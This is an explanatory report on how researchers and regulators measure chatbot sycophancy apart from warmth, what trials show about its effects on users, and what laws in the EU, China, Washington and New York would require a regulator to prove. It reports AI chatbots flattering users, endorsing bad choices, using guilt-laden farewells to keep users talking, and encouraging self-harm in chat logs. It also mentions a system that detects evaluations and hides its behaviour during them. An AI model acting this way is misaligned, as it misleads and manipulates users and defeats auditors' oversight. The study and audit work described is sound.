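In the simplest test, a tester asks a chatbot each question twice, once with a false belief added, and counts how many more mistakes the chatbot makes with the belief than without it. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for the capital of France and adds that they think it is London. The test works only for questions with a known answer, and it doesn't measure praise.

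Other tests challenge the chatbot's answers. In SycEval, a benchmark of mathematical and medical questions, a challenger disputes each answer, using anything from plain contradiction to an invented citation. Any change between right and wrong adds to the chatbot's sycophancy rate, even if the chatbot has corrected a mistake. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, repeated the test on 400 questions with the model GPT-5.6-Luna. When GPT-4o graded the answers, 93 counted as sycophantic, but when the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them, 40 did. The researchers read those 40 and found that half were false alarms. In nine, the model had corrected a wrong answer, and in eleven it had kept to a correct answer in different words.

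A tester can also describe one quarrel twice, from each party's point of view. If a chatbot tells both parties they are right, it is deferring to whoever is talking, and the tester can see this without knowing who was at fault. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test. It gave models a moral dilemma as the user had told it and again in the third person, and checked whether they judged the user more leniently in the user's own telling. A score of 0.5 means the narrator made no difference, and a higher score means deference to the user. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while Llama 4 Scout, whose weights are public, scored 0.56.

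ELEPHANT, a benchmark of "social sycophancy", compares chatbots' replies with people's. It draws partly on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. A language model checks whether each reply validates the user, avoids being direct or accepts the user's framing, and human replies to the same posts provide the baseline. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from the same forum in which the community had blamed the poster. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. Those models are now old, and the community's verdict isn't always right. Isley and colleagues showed people posts where both the top Reddit comment and an AI model had blamed the poster, and the participants disagreed 27 per cent of the time.

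ELEPHANT's measures are worse at separating warmth from sycophancy. Isley and colleagues had a language model rewrite human comments so that they engaged more with the user's point of view but still told the user they were wrong. The rewritten comments kept the original verdict in 97.9 per cent of cases, but they scored much higher for social sycophancy on a scale that combined ELEPHANT's three measures with one of positivity. A regulator who relied on such a score would penalise reply A, the warm and candid one, for its tact. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) may have a similar problem, since its preliminary list of nine facets included "over-affiliation" and "excitement", which could also describe a friendly manner.

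### Scores for models released in 2026

FIGS avoids this problem by scoring sycophancy and care for the user separately. A simulated user sends five messages and presses for a preferred answer, and a language model then judges the whole conversation. The sycophancy score depends on whether the chatbot followed the evidence and kept its praise and blame in proportion. The care score depends on whether it acknowledged what the user had shared, represented it accurately and respected the user's choices. Care in this sense is close to a warm tone, though not quite the same.

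Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight models. With ordinary instructions, the share of conversations in which a model was sycophantic ranged from 26.2 per cent for Grok 4.6 to 64.4 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. About a third of these failures were severe. These rates don't describe everyday use, because the researchers wrote the scenarios to provoke sycophancy. They also drafted two versions of each scenario, and when DeepSeek V4.1 Flash failed only one, they kept that version.

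The rates seem hard to reconcile with the three models that showed almost no deference in moral advice. The models and tasks differ, but pressure from users is probably part of the explanation. A chatbot may give a fair verdict at first and abandon it when the user insists. In FIGS, 94 per cent of the failures the judge cited came after the chatbot's first reply, whereas Isley and colleagues scored single replies.

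Neither benchmark isolates praise. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, do, and their method closely matches the definition of flattery as praise that doesn't depend on merit. They compare the praise in a reply, P, with the praise that the situation warrants, W:

excess praise = max(0, P − W)

P adds up the strength of each compliment, so "That's correct" contributes much less than "That's an exceptionally insightful observation". W, the praise warranted, depends on the quality of the user's contribution minus the quality expected from that user, each on a scale from 0 to 1. A five-year-old who solves a simple sum therefore warrants more praise than an engineer who solves it. W rises with this difference along an S-shaped curve and levels off at a maximum. Two of the researchers labelled 1,000 replies as acceptable or excessive and fitted the curve to some of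 those labels.

By this measure, praise was excessive in 12.0 per cent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 per cent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 per cent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Their developers have since released newer models. The rates depended heavily on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 0.3 per cent for chemistry and 41.9 per cent for moral reasoning, where GPT-5.4's reached 53.9 per cent. When a user offered the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance", Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised its "poetic, contemplative quality".

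Vennemeyer and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's praise varied much less than the situation warranted. They sorted its replies into ten groups by how much praise was warranted. From the lowest group to the highest, warranted praise rose from 0.04 to 8.12, but actual praise rose only from 0.43 to 1.87. The model overpraised poor work and underpraised the best, which suggests that its praise depended only weakly on merit.

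The measure agrees fairly well with human judgments. Given a randomly chosen excessive reply and a randomly chosen acceptable one, it ranks them correctly about 92 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the social sycophancy measures and 70 per cent for GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. With labels from two experienced schoolteachers who knew nothing about the method, the figure was 84 per cent. The measure is less reliable for ranking models with similar scores. In the sample that the researchers labelled by hand, Claude Sonnet 4.6 praised excessively slightly more often than GPT-5.4, the reverse of the automated result.

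### Evidence that warmth brings sycophancy with it

Even if testers can score flattery and warmth separately, developers may not be able to change one without changing the other. The best-known evidence that the two are linked comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, who had GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 real conversations. They instructed it to make the replies warmer but keep the meaning and facts the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten conversations and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

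The warmer models made more mistakes on all four tests. The paper's summary gives an increase of 10 to 30 percentage points, but the average increase on plain questions was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Most of the 11 points seems to reflect general inaccuracy, since the models were already about 7 points worse on plain questions. The remaining 4 points or so are the better estimate of how much sycophancy the training added.

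Any training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than before to 13 points lower, which suggests that warmth caused the increase in errors. Simply instructing models to be warm had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They rebuilt the dataset at about ten times the size and, unlike the earlier study, also trained models on the original replies with no change of tone. This did at least as much damage as warm training. A version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, fell from 82 to 55 per cent on a test of school mathematics after training on the unchanged replies, and to 59 per cent after training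 on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to the mismatch between the casual conversations used for training and the tests.

Their result weakens the claim that warmth makes models less accurate, although it doesn't explain why cold training on the same conversations did so little harm. It has much less bearing on sycophancy. On their test for it, Llama-3.1-8B avoided the sycophantic answer only 3.7 per cent of the time before any training and 3.6 per cent after warm training, so it had almost no room to get worse. Their main training experiments also used only small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

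The warmth study doesn't prove that friendliness causes flattery, for another reason as well. The warm style that Ibrahim and colleagues trained included "validating language" as well as empathy and informality, so some of the training examples may have taught approval directly. A developer who wanted warmth without flattery would choose different examples, such as one that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest, a skilled therapist disagreeing kindly.

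### Evidence that they come apart

Isley and colleagues found that receptiveness and deference are linked but can be separated. Telling the models to engage more receptively with the user's perspective raised Claude Sonnet 5's deference score from 0.47 to 0.56 and Gemini 3.7 Flash's from 0.49 to 0.54. When each model instead wrote its answer first and then revised only the manner, keeping its original judgement, both became much more receptive, while their deference scores ended at 0.48 and 0.50. The order of the steps mattered, apparently because a model that has already reached a verdict has less opportunity to soften it.

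The FIGS scores also show that a model can be low in sycophancy without being cold. Grok 4.6 and GPT-6-Astra were sycophantic about equally often, in 26.2 and 27.4 per cent of conversations, but Grok 4.6 failed the test of care in 26.4 per cent and GPT-6-Astra in only 0.9 per cent.

Crude attempts to remove sycophancy do make chatbots colder. When Pulipaka and colleagues instructed the models to put accuracy first, Gemini 3.8 Flash's sycophancy rate fell from 64.4 to 7.4 per cent, but its failures of care rose from 5.5 to 41.8 per cent. This supports the warning that companies will over-correct. A longer set of instructions, which asked for firm judgements and proportionate warmth together, did better on all four models that the researchers tried:

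| Model | Sycophancy with ordinary instructions | Sycophancy with balanced instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4% | 24.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1% | 28.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4% | 8.2% |

With the balanced instructions, no model failed the test of care in more than two of 110 conversations, which was no worse than before. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote these instructions with their own scoring rules in mind, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. Like Isley and colleagues' method, the instructions steer a model after it has been trained, so the results don't show that a company can train a model to be warm without flattering. Pulipaka and colleagues say that no training method for removing sycophancy is yet established.

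Research on models' internal activity gives some reason to think more precise training is possible. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for patterns of activity that accompany three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, they subtracted the model's average activity on examples without it from the average on examples with it, which gives a direction in the model's internal space. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical. By layer 25 they were nearly at right angles to each other, and the direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

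The researchers then added these directions to the model's activity while it was answering. Strengthening the praise direction produced more praise but left agreement almost unchanged, and the agreement directions were similarly selective. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traced agreement to a few attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Disabling these heads greatly reduced sycophantic agreement and left factual accuracy largely intact.

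These experiments separate praise from agreement, so a ban on praise may not stop a chatbot from endorsing bad plans. They don't separate flattery from deserved praise, which would require someone to look at the work being praised. The praise in the 2025 experiments consisted of phrases such as "You are fantastic", and Vennemeyer and colleagues did not distinguish sincere from sycophantic versions. A developer who turned down the praise direction might remove the honest compliment in reply A along with the extravagant ones in reply B.

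### An invented audit

This invented audit shows how a tester could measure flattery apart from warmth. Graders read a large set of short stories without knowing who wrote them, and pick 100 they agree are strong and 100 they agree are weak. The tester submits all 200 to two chatbots and records whether each reply praises the story as a whole. Praise for one passage, as in reply A, doesn't count. Other raters score the tone of the replies and find the two chatbots equally warm.

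| | Selective chatbot | Lavish chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Strong stories praised, out of 100 | 90 | 95 |
| Weak stories praised, out of 100 | 20 | 88 |
| Gap | 70 points | 7 points |
| Share of praised stories that are strong | 82% | 52% |
| Warmth of tone | Equal | Equal |

A tester could not tell these chatbots apart by tone alone, but could identify the lavish one as a flatterer from the gap in praise rates. The fourth row shows why. Half of the 200 stories are strong, so before any praise a writer has a 50 per cent chance of having written a strong one. Praise from the selective chatbot raises that chance to 82 per cent, because 90 of the 110 stories it praised were strong. Praise from the lavish chatbot raises it only to 52 per cent, so the writer learns almost nothing from it. Eylon and Heyd made this point when they compared flattery to counterfeit money.

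The difference is too large to be luck. With 100 stories of each kind, the margin of error is about 10 points for the selective chatbot's gap and 8 points for the lavish chatbot's. The lavish chatbot's true gap could be zero, but it is very unlikely to be near 70.

The tester also has to check how often the chatbot praises weak stories, because a chatbot that never praised anything would have a gap of zero without flattering anyone. Counting compliments isn't enough either, since a chatbot that praised 55 strong and 55 weak stories would give as many as the selective one, but writers couldn't use them to judge their work. A better audit would also score how strong the praise is, because a yes-or-no count would miss the difference between calling weak stories "nice" and strong ones "superb."

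Even an improved version would test only praise in a first reply. It wouldn't detect reply C, where the chatbot urges the user to quit the course, or reply D, where it acts hurt at a goodbye. It could also miss a chatbot that starts candid but gives in when the writer protests, as many models did in FIGS.

### Where no standard of merit exists

The audit uses only stories that the graders agree about, so its result may not hold for other stories. If the tester adds stories that divide readers, a chatbot may look like a flatterer because it shares a minority taste. People also disagree about which praise is excessive. The two schoolteachers who labelled replies for Vennemeyer and colleagues each had more than 30 years of classroom experience, but they agreed only moderately on this, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

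Grief is a harder case, because the quality of the work may not matter. Suppose a man writes a clumsy poem for his mother's funeral and shows it to a chatbot, which calls it beautiful. An audit would record praise for weak work, but he probably wasn't asking for an assessment, and the chatbot hasn't misled him about anything he wanted to know. If he then says he plans to submit the poem to a magazine, its quality matters, and the same compliment could mislead him.

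It is hard to decide what to expect of beginners. Vennemeyer and colleagues used a language model to estimate the ability of each imaginary user, but a real chatbot often has no information about whether its user is a novice or a professional. Vennemeyer and colleagues also point out that norms of praise differ between cultures, and that a service for children may reasonably give much more encouragement than one that advises experts. They therefore made the standard adjustable, so a chatbot's flattery rate depends partly on where the tester sets the standard.

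A tester can avoid some of the difficulty of separating flattery from warmth by comparing a beginner's work only with other work by the same beginner. Even a very encouraging teacher usually likes one of a child's drawings more than another, and a chatbot that praises them all in the same words doesn't help the child see which is better.

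## Whether flattery changes decisions and harms people

New York's ban on flattering children requires no evidence that the flattery affects them. The EU bans require distorted decisions and significant harm, and the Chinese measures probably require dependence and damaged relationships. Researchers have looked for all of these effects in people, but they have mostly studied agreement, not praise. Their results are therefore more relevant to reply C, which endorses quitting the course, than to reply B, which only overpraises the story.

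### Quarrels and apologies

Cheng and colleagues, who found that models often excuse people whom a Reddit community had blamed, also tested how such replies affect recipients. In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In another, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o.

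People whose chatbot took their side felt more in the right, by about 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined disputes and 1 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour, by 1.45 and 0.49 points respectively. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher.

For the imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, making some sound like a close friend and others like a machine while keeping the content the same. The friendly tone had no detectable effect on how people judged the dispute, which is good evidence that the harm came from the agreement rather than the warmth.

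The extent of the harm is less clear. The live experiment compared the agreeable chatbot with one instructed to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The two groups could have differed because agreement made people stubborn, because criticism made them contrite, or both. Ibrahim and colleagues later compared an affirming chatbot with a neutral one in a 1,099-person experiment on conflicts. One conversation with the affirming chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, so both results may be right, but some of the original effect probably came from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues also recorded only what people intended to do, not whether they apologised.

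### Choices with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured choices instead of intentions. They gave about 1,500 American adults ten tasks each from a set of 30, such as sharing money with a stranger, choosing investments or estimating a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, on others they talked to one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning, and on the rest they used no chatbot.

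The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet the gap between people with opposite leanings narrowed by 0.22 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ, so this is a modest change.) The gap would have widened if the chatbot had pushed people further in the direction they already favoured. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent had predicted that it would widen.

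The likely explanation is that even a biased adviser provides information. The chatbot mentioned facts and objections that people had not considered, and their accuracy rose slightly on questions with a right answer. People also seem to have allowed for the chatbot's tendency to agree. Those who rarely used AI moved less towards the middle, perhaps because they had not learned to make this allowance.

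Extra sycophancy weakened the effect, so it changed people's decisions compared with a less sycophantic chatbot. But it did not leave people detectably further apart than they were when deciding without a chatbot. In a case under the EU ban, a regulator would therefore want to compare the flattering chatbot with a candid one, while the company would prefer to compare it with no chatbot.

These tasks were very different from deciding to leave a course to write. The sums were small, and nobody submitted their own work or had used the chatbot for months. Someone who allows for a chatbot's bias about investments may still believe its praise for a story they have spent a year on.

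People often report following personal advice from chatbots. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, ran a randomised trial with 2,302 British participants. Of those who discussed a personal matter with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75 per cent later reported following its advice. The figure was 60 per cent for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations, according to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*. The participants' well-being did not improve as a result.

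Reply C may be less dangerous than this result suggests, because the trial did not compare sycophantic advice with candid advice, and some people would have done the same thing anyway. More people may also resist reply C than the 75 per cent figure implies, because "Real writers trust their instincts" is a poor justification. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI system had justified badly.

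### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment on whether a chatbot can change people's minds without their noticing. The participants were 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used a chatbot that the researchers had built. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot discreetly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, when the conversation offered an opening. The other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

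The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point of support for the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

The difference is partly because the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page, 40 per cent of the people in the covert group never encountered the argument. But even if the whole effect came from the other 60 per cent, it would average only about 0.06 standard deviations among them.

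Flattery doesn't need such an opening, because a chatbot can praise whatever the user brings. It also pushes people toward views and choices they already favor, whereas the chatbot in Velez and colleagues' experiment argued against people's views. The experiment therefore doesn't show that months of flattery are harmless, but it does show that regulators can't assume many small, hidden influences add up to a large one. It is also evidence against treating hidden influence as the most powerful kind, although open argument may be legitimate because it gives people reasons to consider.

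### Staying after a goodbye

The clearest evidence of a changed decision concerns reply D, in which the chatbot acts hurt when the user leaves. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had a language model pose as a user and say goodbye 200 times on each of six companion apps. Five of the apps used a manipulative tactic in an average of 37 per cent of their replies. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did, so companies can evidently avoid such replies.

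De Freitas and colleagues sorted the tactics into six types and tested five of them on 1,161 adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either an ordinary farewell or a manipulative one. They could then leave or continue for up to ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
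| It exists only for the user and needs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| The user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| The user has not answered its question | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| It grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| It has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

In the reply closest to D, the companion says it needs the user to stay. This reply delayed people by about 26 seconds on average, a real effect but a trivial harm. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed longer after manipulative farewells. Some were angry enough to answer back, and the promise of one more thing made people curious. About three quarters of those who wrote back after a manipulative farewell repeated that they were leaving.

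The participants had used the companion for only 15 minutes, and guilt might work better on someone who has talked to it every night for a year. Still, the most effective tactic was a teaser that involves neither distress nor guilt, so it does not clearly fit Washington's list. A regulator would have to apply the more general ban on manipulative engagement techniques or the item on statements designed to discourage breaks.

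### Dependence and real relationships

Only a longer study can show whether approval makes people dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues ran one for three weeks with 1,364 American adults. Participants discussed personal problems in 12 sessions with an affirming, neutral or challenging chatbot, while a control group had no chatbot. The chatbots had identical instructions on tone and were meant to differ only in how they responded to the user's views.

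By the end, people who used the affirming chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among people who used the neutral chatbot. The affirming group was also less satisfied with their real social interactions, scoring 5.51 against the neutral group's 5.70. Both effects are about 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, a randomly chosen person from the affirming group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

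This is the closest thing to experimental support for Chen Zihan's argument that constant pleasing damages real relationships. But the damage was limited. People who used the affirming chatbot spent as much time with others, and felt as well understood by them, as people in the neutral group. Their emotional well-being was no worse, and they did not become less humble about their opinions. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which approval could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effects may be smaller in everyday use.

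The trial separates approval from tone better than any other, but users may not distinguish the two. In an earlier experiment with 391 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the affirming chatbot felt considerably more understood and cared for, by 0.54 standard deviations, although the instructions on tone were again the same. People seem to experience agreement as a kind of warmth. If a company removes the agreement, users may therefore call its chatbot cold even if its tone hasn't changed.

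A chatbot can also make people attached without flattering them. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences, which goes further than a friendly tone. In the study, 2,028 British adults each talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks.

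People who used a relationship-seeking version were 6 points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and more interested in having an AI companion in future. Over the month they found it less engaging but grew more attached to it. The moderately relationship-seeking version had the strongest effect, because the most intense one put people off. Using these versions didn't measurably improve or harm people's emotional or social health. A law that made dependence its only test would therefore cover chatbots that make people attached by joking with them and confiding in them, even if the chatbots never flatter anyone.

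Other trials give mixed results:

- Fang and colleagues' four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), varied how people talked to a chatbot and what they talked about. According to the summary in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), these differences had no significant effect, but people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it.
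- *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day or played word games. Four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming.
- Fréget, Reshef and Senik asked a random group of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days. Compared with people who carried on as usual, they became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often.

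The French result is the most worrying, and because participants were randomly assigned, it is hard to explain by lonely people seeking out chatbots. But it concerns personal conversations with AI in general. The researchers did not vary how agreeable the chatbots were, so a candid chatbot might have had the same effect, in which case a ban on flattery would not help.

Long-term evidence is weaker because nobody has assigned people to use an AI companion for a year. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. People who had used companions intensively tended to continue, and those who used them more at the time of the second survey spent less time with others in person and reported lower well-being. The links were small, and the second survey measured companion use, time with others and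 well-being at the same time, so it can't show which came first. Nearly two thirds of the original users did not take part again, and they may have fared differently.

### Delusions and other serious harm

The most serious reports concern people who came to believe something false and dangerous while a chatbot agreed with them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 390,000 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 people who reported severe psychological harm after long use. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), summarises the results. Sycophancy was pervasive, and the chatbots also claimed to be sentient and returned users' declarations of intimacy. When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4 per cent of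 cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10 per cent. When users expressed violent thoughts about others, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

These logs show how approval can accompany a delusion as it grows, and some of the replies were dangerous whatever effect they had. They can't show how often approval causes delusions, because Moore and colleagues selected people who already believed that chatbots had harmed them and left out the millions of users who received similar praise and remained well. The chatbots also did more than flatter, so it is hard to tell how much the flattery contributed. For example, a chatbot that claims to be conscious might mislead a vulnerable person without paying a compliment.

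One plausible mechanism, however, is that people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already believe, and an agreeable chatbot supplies it on request. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) studied this in 557 people who had to discover a hidden rule, a task that people often fail because they test only examples that fit their first guess. Conlon and Schwardmann cite the work as evidence that AI may strengthen this bias. The task takes only about five minutes, though, so the findings may not apply to delusions that develop over weeks.

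JCOTS reviewed the wider research in August 2026 and found growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little evidence that chatbots' design features cause such harm across the population. Many studies are small, short or unrepresentative, and companies change their chatbots faster than researchers can study them. JCOTS also noted that research on minors is limited. This is a serious gap, because the state rules on flattery are meant for minors, while the main experiments on sycophancy and attachment recruited adults. A 15-year-old may be much more susceptible than the average participant, but these experiments don't measure the difference.

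The commission nevertheless recommended legislation. It argued that some users had suffered extreme harm, that voluntary commitments had largely failed with social media, and that companies would keep much of the evidence to themselves without a legal duty to disclose it. The last argument is strong, since waiting for better evidence makes little sense if only the companies can provide it. But it supports compulsory testing and incident reports more directly than a ban on flattery. The commission also wants laws to target design features rather than content.

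### What an average proves about one person

Sorted by legal element, the findings look like this:

| Legal element | Shown on average? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | Partly | Extra sycophancy alters choices compared with less sycophantic advice, but does not drive people further apart than no chatbot does (Conlon and Schwardmann). Clingy farewells briefly delay people who want to leave (De Freitas and colleagues). |
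| Dependence | Attachment yes, dependence in a clinical sense no | Relationship-seeking chatbots increase attachment (Kirk and colleagues). Affirming ones become a closer rival to friends as a source of advice (Ibrahim and colleagues). |
| Damage to real relationships | Slightly | People are a little less satisfied with their social lives but spend as much time with others (Ibrahim and colleagues). |
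| Significant harm | No, not from flattery | Chat logs and individual cases suggest that it happens, but not how often or why (Moore and colleagues). |

Even a firm "yes" in this table would not prove that a chatbot harmed a particular person. Figures from Kirk and colleagues show why. The researchers looked for people who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as an early sign of dependency. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a cold one, one more person showed this pattern. The results imply rates of roughly 25 per cent with relationship-seeking chatbots and 21 per cent with cold ones.

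Suppose 100 people use a relationship-seeking chatbot and 25 of them develop the pattern. About 21 would probably have developed it with a cold chatbot too. If one of the 25 sues, the trial data alone suggest a chance of only about one in six that the chatbot's style made the difference. The chance is about one in three when people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking chatbot are compared with people who discussed politics with a cold one. A claimant who must show that the chatbot was more likely than not the cause would generally need evidence that it at least doubled the risk, or some evidence about their own case.

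An average can also understate what happened to individuals. If a chatbot's style makes some people attached but repels others who would otherwise have become attached, the effects partly cancel out, and the difference in attachment rates will understate how many people became attached because of the style. A trial that finds no change in average well-being may also include people who benefited and people who suffered. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of affirmation were not concentrated among people with weak social ties or agreeable personalities, but their trial could not reveal every kind of vulnerability.

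Rare harm is even harder to detect. Suppose that flattery causes a delusion in one user in 10,000. If the four groups in Ibrahim and colleagues' trial were equal in size, about 340 people used the affirming chatbot. The expected number of cases among them would be 0.03, so the trial would almost certainly find none. But Conlon and Schwardmann report that ChatGPT has a billion weekly users, and at the same rate, 100,000 of them would develop delusions.

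Evidence about one person can sometimes help explain a decision when average results from trials cannot. Allan Brooks subscribed immediately after ChatGPT told him he needed to, and that timing is much better evidence of why he paid than any trial could provide.

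## What a regulator would have to prove

Allan Brooks's immediate payment would help a regulator only under a law that requires proof of an effect on the user. New York's ban on flattery doesn't require this, so the attorney general could rely on transcripts and records of how the company checked users' ages. A European authority would need the transcripts and much more evidence. For each place, the table below shows the rule that comes closest to covering flattery.

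| What the regulator must prove | EU: Article 5(1)(a) | China: Article 8(5) | Washington: clause on praise | New York: clause on flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Yes, a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique | Yes, excessive catering | Yes, excessive praise | Yes, flattery or sycophancy |
| Purpose or knowledge | Disputed, because of the word "purposefully" | No | Yes, praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | No |
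| Effect on the user | Yes, an impaired decision, though a likely effect is enough | Yes, dependence or addiction | No | No |
| Harm | Yes, significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Yes, damage to real relationships | No, except in private suits | No |
| Age or vulnerability | No, but it affects how serious the harm is | No | Yes, a known minor or a chatbot directed at minors | Either a known minor or the lack of a proper age check |

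The Chinese column follows the narrower reading of Article 8(5), as a single combined wrong.

Washington's attorney general must also prove that the company's precautions were inadequate, because the Washington State Legislature's *An Act Relating to regulation of artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026) requires "reasonable measures" against manipulative techniques.

Under New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a company breaks the law if it lets its chatbot flatter users without checking their ages, so the attorney general would not have to prove that any of those users were minors. But if a 15-year-old gets through a proper check with an older brother's ID, the company is liable only if it actually knows that the user is a minor.

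### Evidence of flattery, its effects and harm

Complaints lead a regulator to a chatbot's worst conversations, but the regulator needs a random sample of chat logs to estimate how common they are. If the chatbot flatters users in a tenth of its replies, the rate in a sample of 1,000 replies will usually be between 8 and 12 per cent. A regulator would need to read about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of finding something that happens in one conversation in 1,000. A Chinese regulator should sample users instead of replies, because dependence shows only when someone follows the same people for months.

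A regulator can rarely tell from logs what the chatbot would have said about worse work. It can find out with a blind audit, for example by submitting strong and weak stories through ordinary accounts. Auditors have to conceal the test because a model may behave better when it recognises one. The European Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that learns to identify when it is being evaluated and suspends its undesired behaviour until the evaluation ends.

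Auditors should also run the same stories through an earlier version of the model. If the new version praises weak stories far more often, the regulator knows which training changes to investigate.

The best evidence of an effect on users may come from the company itself. Before a launch, companies often run A/B tests, in which they give two versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Academic experiments on sycophancy have usually had a few hundred people in each group. With 100,000 in each, a company can measure a difference in the share of users who return the next day to within about 0.4 percentage points. The Commission wants authorities to consider what is known about a system's impact on behaviour "in real life", so they could use such results under the EU ban.

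Two versions usually differ in several ways, so people may come back for better answers rather than the flattery. A regulator could ask for a second test in which the company reduces the praise for one group and changes nothing else. Even if the other group came back more often, that wouldn't prove that anyone had become dependent or made a bad decision.

Most proof of harm has to come from outside the company, in medical records, bank statements and the testimony of families. Complaints are more useful here, especially if many similar ones arrive just after an update. They also help show when the company learned of a problem. Under the EU ban, an authority doesn't have to wait for an injury.

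Washington's law applies if the company "knows" that the user is a minor. The account data may include a date of birth or an age estimated by the company's software. But a user may have revealed their age only to the chatbot, for example by mentioning being in ninth grade, and it is uncertain whether the company then "knows" that the user is a minor.

### Evidence of purpose and knowledge

Reward data can show what a company's training encouraged. An investigator can take ordinary replies, add a sentence of undeserved praise to each, and have the company's scoring model grade both versions. If the praise regularly raises the score, training rewarded flattery. The preference data used to train the scoring model may show why, for instance because users gave more thumbs-ups to replies that praised them. But neither the scores nor the preference data proves that anyone at the company noticed.

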